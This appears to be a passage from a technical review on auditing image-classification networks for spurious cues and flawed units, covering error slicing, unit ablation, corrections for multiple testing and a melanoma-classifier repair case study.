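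The distance measure had more mixed results in a controlled experiment. Bykov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 200 classes of ordinary photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then tried to identify the digit outputs as outliers. The version of the distance they used on the ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 had an average AUC of 0.76 across five outlier detection methods, slightly below the 0.80 for ordinary correlation between activations. With the local outlier factor alone, however, the distance scored 0.87 and correlation 0.53. The choice of outlier detector thus matters at least as much as the choice of distance.

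### Working backwards from errors

Another approach is to look for a visual attribute that the network's mistakes have in common. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which uses medical images together with reports or other records, defines an error attribute by comparing error rates within a class:

e(images with the attribute) ≫ e(images without it)

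*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses a second network to find such attributes. This network is an adversarially trained ResNet-50, chosen because its units are easier to visualise than those of an ordinary network. For each class, the method records the second network's last-layer activations for all the training images and marks which images the audited network got wrong. It then selects the 20 features most informative about the errors and uses them to train a decision tree, with at most three levels, that predicts the errors. A branch counts as a failure mode if its error rate is more than 10 percentage points above the class average and it contains more than 20% of the errors.

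In an ordinary ResNet-50, the error rate for purses was 30.85%. The feature most closely linked to the errors represented a buckle. Images with low activation of this feature had an error rate of 41.79% and accounted for 64% of the errors. The paper's other figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses. With about 1,300 images in the class, chance cannot plausibly explain such a gap, even though the method chose the feature from 2,048 candidates.

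The method also works on images grouped by predicted class. When the network predicted "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 20.93% of the time overall and 31.84% of the time when the dog-collar feature was weak. A collar is a spurious cue for a breed, whereas Singla and colleagues consider the buckle a valid feature that the network relies on too heavily. A person has to make this distinction because it can't be drawn from the statistics.

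With one-level trees, 60% of the 1,000 classes had at least one failure mode when the images were grouped by their true label, and 21% did when they were grouped by prediction. With three levels, the figures were 90% and 65%. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners each examined two classes. All of them could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could do so for both. One noticed that a feature linked to errors on seat belts appeared to detect hair.

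These features belong to the second network, so they describe the images but may not correspond to anything inside the audited network. Their link to errors is also only a correlation. For example, purses without buckles might be harder to recognise because they are photographed from the back or partly hidden.

Clustering needs no second network. UDIS, a method by Krishnakumar and colleagues, groups images by the audited network's own last-layer activations and keeps the groups on which the network's accuracy is less than half its overall accuracy. *VISCUIT* (Lee, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) extends this by tracing each group back to units. It compares the group with the most similar one that the network classifies well, and lists the units that are highly active in only one of the two.

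Lee and colleagues demonstrated UDIS on a ResNet-50 that detects smiles with 92.1% accuracy, which they had deliberately trained on faces in which black hair and smiling often occurred together. Several of the groups on which the network performed poorly consisted of people with black hair, and it classified many unsmiling people in these groups as smiling. In one such group, the most active units responded to the area around the forehead, while in a similar but accurate group they responded to the mouth. The example shows that UDIS can expose a planted cue, but Lee and colleagues knew what to look for. They also note that UDIS produces many groups with no clear theme. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises such groups more generally, because they are regions of a network's feature space and need not correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

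*CB-SLICE* (2026) addresses this with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then uses them to predict the class. This makes it possible to separate errors caused by a wrongly predicted concept from errors on rare combinations of correctly predicted ones. These two kinds of error need different remedies. However, the method requires training the extra model and works less well if its concepts are noisy or incomplete, so it again depends partly on a list of concepts.

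All these methods need images in which the cue or the class appears without the other. If every purse in the data had a buckle, the network could rely completely on buckles without making errors that would reveal it. SemanticLens and DORA can still find a buckle unit because they do not depend on mistakes.

### Having a model propose and judge the cues

Recent work automates more of the inspection. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that uses a multimodal language model to propose which attributes a vision model relies on. The agent tests the proposal on new images and revises it if the results don't match. On a benchmark with 18 types of reliance, it did better than versions that stopped at their first conclusion.

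*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a model to judge the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on chest X-rays. The classifier under study is meant to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The judge sees X-rays with highlights where a feature is strongest, and rates the feature from 0 (clear evidence of the disease) to 10 (clearly spurious). Its instructions include cues such as chest drains, electrodes, image borders and printed text. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so a classifier that detects drains can do well on patients already diagnosed and fail on those who still need a diagnosis.

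An auditing model of this kind makes errors of its own. In the labelling test described earlier, where a higher score means that a label's pictures activate the unit more, SemanticLens averaged 0.54, 0.52 and 0.49 with three versions of CLIP. Leaving out the phrase "a photograph of" lowered all three averages, to between 0.43 and 0.50. A unit whose alignment is close to zero could therefore move from "valid" to "unexpected" when the examiner changes the auditing model or the wording.

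The auditing model may also share the bias under investigation. If oxen often appear with carts in CLIP's training data too, CLIP may represent a cart as similar to an ox. The audit could then match a cart unit to a valid concept. Bykov and colleagues found that CLIP has geographical units of its own, with those for India, China and Japan close together. Repeating the audit with a second model and looking at the patches reduce the risk, although two models trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

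### Backgrounds that are legitimate evidence

Even a perfect judge could not tell whether a cue is misleading without knowing what the network is for. Snow makes a fox more likely than a zebra, and a person identifying a blurred animal would use that cue too. Singla and colleagues point out that removing a predictive but spurious feature, such as food when the network is recognizing plates, often lowers ordinary accuracy. Test images usually contain the same correlation, so a drop in test accuracy without the cue is not a reason to keep it.

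It is more useful to ask whether the cue will still appear with the class where people use the network. Snow may remain good evidence of an animal's class for a wildlife camera that stays in one place, but copyright notices have no lasting connection with oxen anywhere. It also matters whether the background only adds to the evidence from the object or can replace it. The generated pictures without oxen test whether the background can replace the object, and the same test would work for any other background that an audit finds.

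### Cues without a unit of their own

Searching individual units works best when one unit carries much of the evidence. In VGG-16, no unit supplied more than 8.0% of the relevance for "Ox", so a cue for that class could be spread over a dozen units that each look unimportant. A sparse autoencoder may gather such a cue into one feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained one on the last stage of a ConvNeXt that identifies aircraft. Blurring the regions where selected features were active reduced the evidence for the predicted class more than blurring random regions did, especially when the blur included neighbouring positions. But individual features were not always clean or decisive on their own, because the evidence was spread over several features and positions.

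For spread-out cues, it can be better to start by altering the image rather than examining units. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes one patch of the image at a time and checks whether the patches that matter most lie inside the box around the object. This requires the boxes but no list of cues. A vision transformer can process just the remaining patches, but a CNN needs something to fill the gap, and the edges of a grey square may activate units.

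Some cues are invisible to people and would not match any text. Erukude and colleagues describe experiments by Dhar and Shamir, who cut a 20×20-pixel piece of apparently blank background from every image in several datasets and trained CNNs on these pieces alone. On a set of face photographs, the network identified the person with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 3.57% for guessing. On endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The blank pieces presumably contain traces of the camera or lighting. These results show that the datasets contain such a cue, but not that a network trained on the whole images uses it. One could test this by swapping backgrounds between classes and measuring whether the network's predictions change.

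## Confirming that a flaw matters, and repairing it

A unit that detects watermarks does no harm if later layers ignore it. The usual test is ablation, which measures the effect of removing the unit:

Δ = loss without the unit − loss of the full network

The loss can be the error rate or a finer measure based on the network's scores, which also reflects changes too small to alter a predicted label. One can compare the outputs with the correct labels or with the full network's predictions. If removing a unit corrects the predictions for 30 images and makes 30 others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 60 predictions have changed.

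### Choosing a replacement value

Ablation usually sets the unit to zero or to its average activation. Suppose unit A is at 0 on 90% of images and at 10 on the rest, while unit B always lies between 8 and 12. Setting A to zero matches what normally happens on an image without A's pattern, whereas setting it to its average of 1 gives it a value it never takes. For B, the average of 10 is a normal value, but zero is unlike anything the later layers received from it during training.

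Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a unit's output. Deletion removes the information the unit carried. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, which may make the image look like a different one or contradict what other units encode. Only deletion measures the unit's importance. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the network's predictions least. For the median component of the language model GPT-2 small, the loss with this constant was 11% of the loss with zero and 33% of the loss with the average. Those components were attention heads and whole blocks, so the percentages may not apply to convolutional units.

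Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found the opposite in CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. Replacing activations with averages did more damage than replacing them with zeros, possibly because many units after a ReLU resemble unit A. A simple safeguard is to repeat the main tests with another replacement value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for language models. If zeros and averages give different answers, Li and Janson's constant is worth the extra computation.

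Where one makes the change in the network also matters. Zeroing a filter's weights may leave a non-zero feature map if batch normalisation follows, because normalisation subtracts a stored average and adds a constant. In ResNet-50, the network also adds each block's input to the output of the block's last layer, which can make the feature map non-zero even if that output is zero. Setting the activation to a fixed value after this addition and the ReLU avoids both problems.

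### Overall accuracy and accuracy per class

Two studies from 2018 seemed to disagree about whether easily interpreted units matter. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its strongest class, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for oxen and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading.

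Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also measured each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, and removing more selective units tended to cause larger losses.

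However, the class that loses the most accuracy can do so by chance. Suppose removing a unit from an ImageNet classifier makes a random 2% of the predictions wrong and corrects another random 2%. With 50 validation images per class, one or two of the 1,000 classes would lose 10 points of accuracy or more. Zhou and colleagues had 200 images per class for their place network, so a 10-point loss there means 20 images, which random changes on this scale would practically never cause.

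In later work described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training and found that networks do not need it and that it can sometimes impair them. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) explains that ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to develop them. An examiner looking for flaws in a trained network needs to know whether it uses those units for each class, which ablation can show.

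### Units that compensate for each other

Suppose two units each activate at 4 on images of dogs and at 0 on all other images, and the network predicts "dog" if the sum of their activations exceeds 3.

| Units removed | Sum for a dog image | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | Dog |
| First only | 4 | Dog |
| Second only | 4 | Dog |
| Both | 0 | Not a dog |

Removing either unit alone has no effect, so testing units one at a time would make both seem unimportant. Removing both lowers accuracy on dog images from 100% to 0%. Neuron Shapley, a method by Ghorbani and Zou described in *Unboxing the Black Box*, accounts for such interactions. It scores each unit by the average drop in accuracy when that unit is removed, taken over different orders of removal. In the example, accuracy doesn't change when whichever unit is removed first, but drops by 100 points when the other is removed, so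 each scores 50. A network with thousands of units has too many orders to try, so the method estimates the scores from a sample.

Another approach is to remove units in groups. For each kind of place, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, always choosing the one whose removal further lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by an average of 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. They chose the units on the same images that they used to measure the drop, which exaggerates it somewhat, but not enough to explain the contrast with random units.

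Removing groups of filters can also show where different classes depend on different layers. Meyes and colleagues removed 10% or 25% of the filters in each convolutional layer of VGG-19. Some layers mattered much more than others, and the same removal could hurt one class far more than the average class.

If a feature is spread over many units, one can remove its direction from the layer instead. For a direction d of length 1, the altered activations are

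x′ = x − (x · d) d

If a watermark produces activations of 3 and 4 in two units, its direction is d = (0.6, 0.8) and its strength along d is 5. Zeroing the first unit leaves a strength of 3.2, or 64% of the original, while subtracting the component along d removes all of it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends subtracting the direction in networks with redundant units. In the language model it examines, removing a single interpretable unit hardly changed the predictions, because many other units carried the same feature.

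The training method also affects how much accuracy a network loses when units are removed. When Zhou and colleagues trained the place network with dropout on whole channels of its last convolutional layer, the largest accuracy loss that removing a unit caused for any class became much smaller for all the units in that layer. Batch normalisation had a similar but weaker effect. Dropout can also encourage duplicate units, but Morcos and colleagues point out that a network needs only enough copies of a feature to withstand the share of units that dropout usually removes. They trained small digit networks with dropout on randomly relabelled images, and these networks withstood the removal of units up to about the dropout rate, but beyond that their accuracy fell quickly. An examiner therefore needs to remove a larger share of units than training did before concluding that the network doesn't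 depend on them.

### Controls for false discoveries

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested thousands of regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar errors in the study of neural networks. In a language model with random weights, some activation patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive.

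A search through the 2,048 units of ResNet-50's last layer has the same problem. If no unit has any real effect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will still flag about 102 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a unit needs a p-value below 0.000024. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position k at which

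p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / 2,048

It then accepts the units up to that position. For the cutoff to fall at the tenth position, for example, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.00024. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted units to 5%, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false discovery.

Such small p-values are hard to obtain by comparison with random units. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped the units of image classifiers by their connections or correlations. They then compared the damage from removing each group with that from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. If removing a group does more damage than removing any of the 19, its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, which is too large to be significant after correcting for thousands of tests. They therefore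 combined the results of all the groups in a network into one test, then applied Benjamini–Hochberg across networks and methods. Their groups were important more often than chance would predict, but not always more important on average than random ones.

To test individual units, an examiner can split the images in half, use one half to search the whole layer and choose, say, ten candidates, and use the other half only to test those ten. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.005, which 199 random removals are enough to reach. Testing on new images also prevents a unit from passing because of a few odd photographs that led to its selection.

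Correcting for the number of tests is not always enough, since a random network can produce effects well above chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in random transformers, and attribution maps still looked plausible after the weights were randomized. The remedy is to run the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. This control suits measures such as clarity, polysemanticity and alignment with a text, but not ablation, because a random classifier already performs at chance. A better comparison for ablation is to remove random units or random directions from the trained network. Zhou and colleagues found that removing single units reduced accuracy on particular classes more than removing random directions did.

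### Comparing a trained layer with a random one

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) randomized the weights of a single layer and left the rest of the network unchanged, to separate what the layer has learned from what its architecture determines. They measured how well a linear formula can reconstruct a layer's input patch from its output at the same position. They scored the reconstruction with R², as in the comparison of DUNE with sparse autoencoders, where 1 is perfect. They fitted the formula on patches from 40,000 images and calculated R² on patches from 8,000 others.

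In one stage of ResNet-50, four 3×3 layers each take 1,152 input values per position and output 128. Their R² values are 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The last layer's lower R² does not by itself show that it discards information the second layer keeps, because their inputs differ. The second layer's patches contain about 3.5 independent patterns per output channel and the last layer's contain 7.6, so the last layer has more to compress.

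To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues gave each layer random weights, kept its input patches the same, and calculated

gap = R² with trained weights − R² with random weights

In 10 of 13 networks the average gap was negative, meaning that the trained layers preserved slightly less of their inputs than random weights would have. A classifier has to discard details that do not help to identify the class, so this loss is not in itself a flaw. In ResNet-50 the average gap was −0.003. Spiridonov and colleagues treat gaps below about 0.01 as too small to interpret, so training seems to have had no net effect there.

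That average combines effects in opposite directions. Copying one property of the trained weights at a time into the random layers separates them. In ResNet-50, the trained singular vectors, which determine the patterns that a layer combines, raised R² by 0.035. The trained singular values lowered it by 0.021, and matching how often each channel is active lowered it by 0.022. A layer can therefore have learned something even when the gap is near zero.

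The control also shows when the cause lies in earlier layers. The last layer of a ResNet-18 had an R² of 0.93 after training on CIFAR-10, but only 0.49 after training on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two networks was 0.060 with trained weights and 0.057 with random ones, so almost all of it must come from the inputs the layers receive.

Spiridonov and colleagues also fixed some of their criteria before looking at the results, which prevents choosing a threshold to get the desired answer. Two of these criteria, which applied to more flexible reconstruction formulas, were not met. Such formulas often kept improving as they grew, and some achieved a positive R² even after the patches were shuffled. The linear formula and the most flexible one still gave the gap the same sign in 18 of 20 cases, so comparisons between trained and random layers are more reliable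 than the R² values.

### A skin-lesion network with misleading cues

Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to examine and repair a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. They trained the network on ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up photographs. They labelled the network's units using a list of concepts and a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. The list included signs that dermatologists look for, such as an irregular border or several colours, and cues that should not affect the diagnosis.

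Some units matched the dermatologists' signs. Others responded to a ruler (unit 403), a blue plaster (unit 508) and reddened skin (unit 272). The network used red skin and plasters as strong evidence for "other", and rulers as slightly stronger evidence for "melanoma" than for "other". It could therefore classify a melanoma next to a plaster as "other".

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they pruned 40 of the 512 units in the penultimate layer, all labelled as misleading cues, without further training. In the second, they retrained the network after removing training images that contained the cues and pasting artificial versions of the cues onto random images, so that the cues no longer indicated the diagnosis.

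Both repairs raised accuracy on test images without the cues, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Even if 500 of the 2,533 test images showed melanomas, that increase would mean only seven more correct diagnoses. Dreyer and colleagues had also used the test images to label the units, and they did not compare the pruned network with one with 40 random units removed. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that they pruned the right units.

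A better test is to add the cues to clean images. For rulers and plasters, Dreyer and colleagues copied the objects from other test photographs. For red skin, they blended every pixel with a fixed shade of red:

new value = 0.7 × old value + 0.3 × (231, 128, 151)

A light brown pixel with red, green and blue values of (200, 150, 130) becomes about (209, 143, 136). This change lowered the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Retraining strongly reduced the network's sensitivity to all three cues, whereas pruning had reduced it only slightly.

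The direction of these errors is surprising because, if the network treats red skin as evidence for "other", reddening a harmless lesion should make the correct answer more likely. Possibly the blend also changes the colour of the lesion, and unusual colours are a sign of melanoma. The test may therefore measure sensitivity to colour in general as well as reliance on red skin. Colouring only the skin around the lesion would separate the two.

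Removing the 40 units did not remove the sensitivity. The penultimate layer may contain other units that respond partly to redness but had a different best label. Colour also affects every earlier layer, and can then influence the output through units for borders or textures. Finding a unit that responds to a cue therefore shows that the network encodes the cue, but not that the cue affects the diagnosis only through that unit.

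### Choosing between pruning and retraining

Pruning takes seconds and needs no new images, so it is a good first test of how much a suspected unit matters. It is suitable as a permanent repair only if the unwanted behaviour disappears when the examiner adds the cue to new images. Retraining takes more computation and requires data in which the cue and the class occur independently. It also changes the other units, so the examiner has to repeat the search. Unit 272 may detect something else afterwards, and another unit may detect red skin.

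Pruning a unit and then retraining on the old data can undo the repair, because the cue still helps predict the labels in that data. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked all the weights of image classifiers by size, set a tenth of them to zero at a time, and retrained the rest. Removing the largest tenth left accuracy 10–20% below its original level. But this lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost completely after losing other parts of the top tenth. They removed single weights instead of whole units and did not study misleading cues. Still, if networks can compensate for lost weights this readily, they may also rebuild an unwanted detector.

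A weight's size is also a poor predictor of its effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues removed weights one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy changed. The largest tenth of the weights and the tenth with the most effect shared at most about 25% of their members, compared with 10% for unrelated rankings. Removing small weights may therefore reduce accuracy more than expected, and a repair based on size needs the same tests as any other.

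| Kind of flaw | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate kernels | Delete blank filters, or train a smaller network | Accuracy before and after retraining, including on altered images |
| Feature-map artefacts | Change the padding or input size, then retrain | Blank image, and a map of scores for an object at many positions |
| Mixed units | Split the unit if its patterns need separate treatment; otherwise leave it | Ablation of each part on new images of both patterns |
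| Duplicate units | Merge the copies and add their outgoing weights | Outputs before any retraining, which should hardly change |
| Missing or wrong relationships | Add images with the rare combinations of attributes, then retrain | Accuracy on those combinations, and the relationships inside the network |
| Spurious cues | Retrain on data in which the cue does not indicate the class | Images with the cue but without the object, and the reverse |

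The retest should use different kinds of images from the repair. Dreyer and colleagues pasted artificial cues onto the training images and then tested the network partly with pasted cues, so the retrained network may have learned to ignore only pasted objects. Real photographs of melanomas next to plasters would be a harder test, but their test set had none. Every retest should also measure accuracy on ordinary test images, since a repair for one class can damage another.

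### A finding record

A written record makes it easier for someone else to check a finding or to repeat the tests after the network changes. This one covers the unit for red skin in Dreyer and colleagues' network:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | VGG-16 with batch normalisation, trained on ISIC 2019 to distinguish melanoma from other lesions |
| Layer | Penultimate layer, 512 units |
| Unit | 272 |
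| Suspected flaw | Spurious cue: reddened skin counts as evidence for "other" |
| Evidence | The 20 test images that activate the unit most match "red skin" in a CLIP model for skin lesions; the unit is highly relevant to "other" |
| Measure | Change in accuracy when a 30% red overlay covers clean test images |
| Controls | Clean images without the overlay; no random set of 40 units, no random-weight network, and no separate images for discovery |
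| Effect on output | Unknown for unit 272 alone; with this and the other labelled units removed (40 in total), accuracy on reddened non-melanoma images still falls by over 20% |
| Repair | Retraining without the affected images and with artificial cues on random images, which greatly reduces the sensitivity |
| Remaining doubt | The overlay also colours the lesion and shifts predictions in an unexpected direction; other units may carry the same cue; there are no real photographs of melanomas on reddened skin to test the repair |
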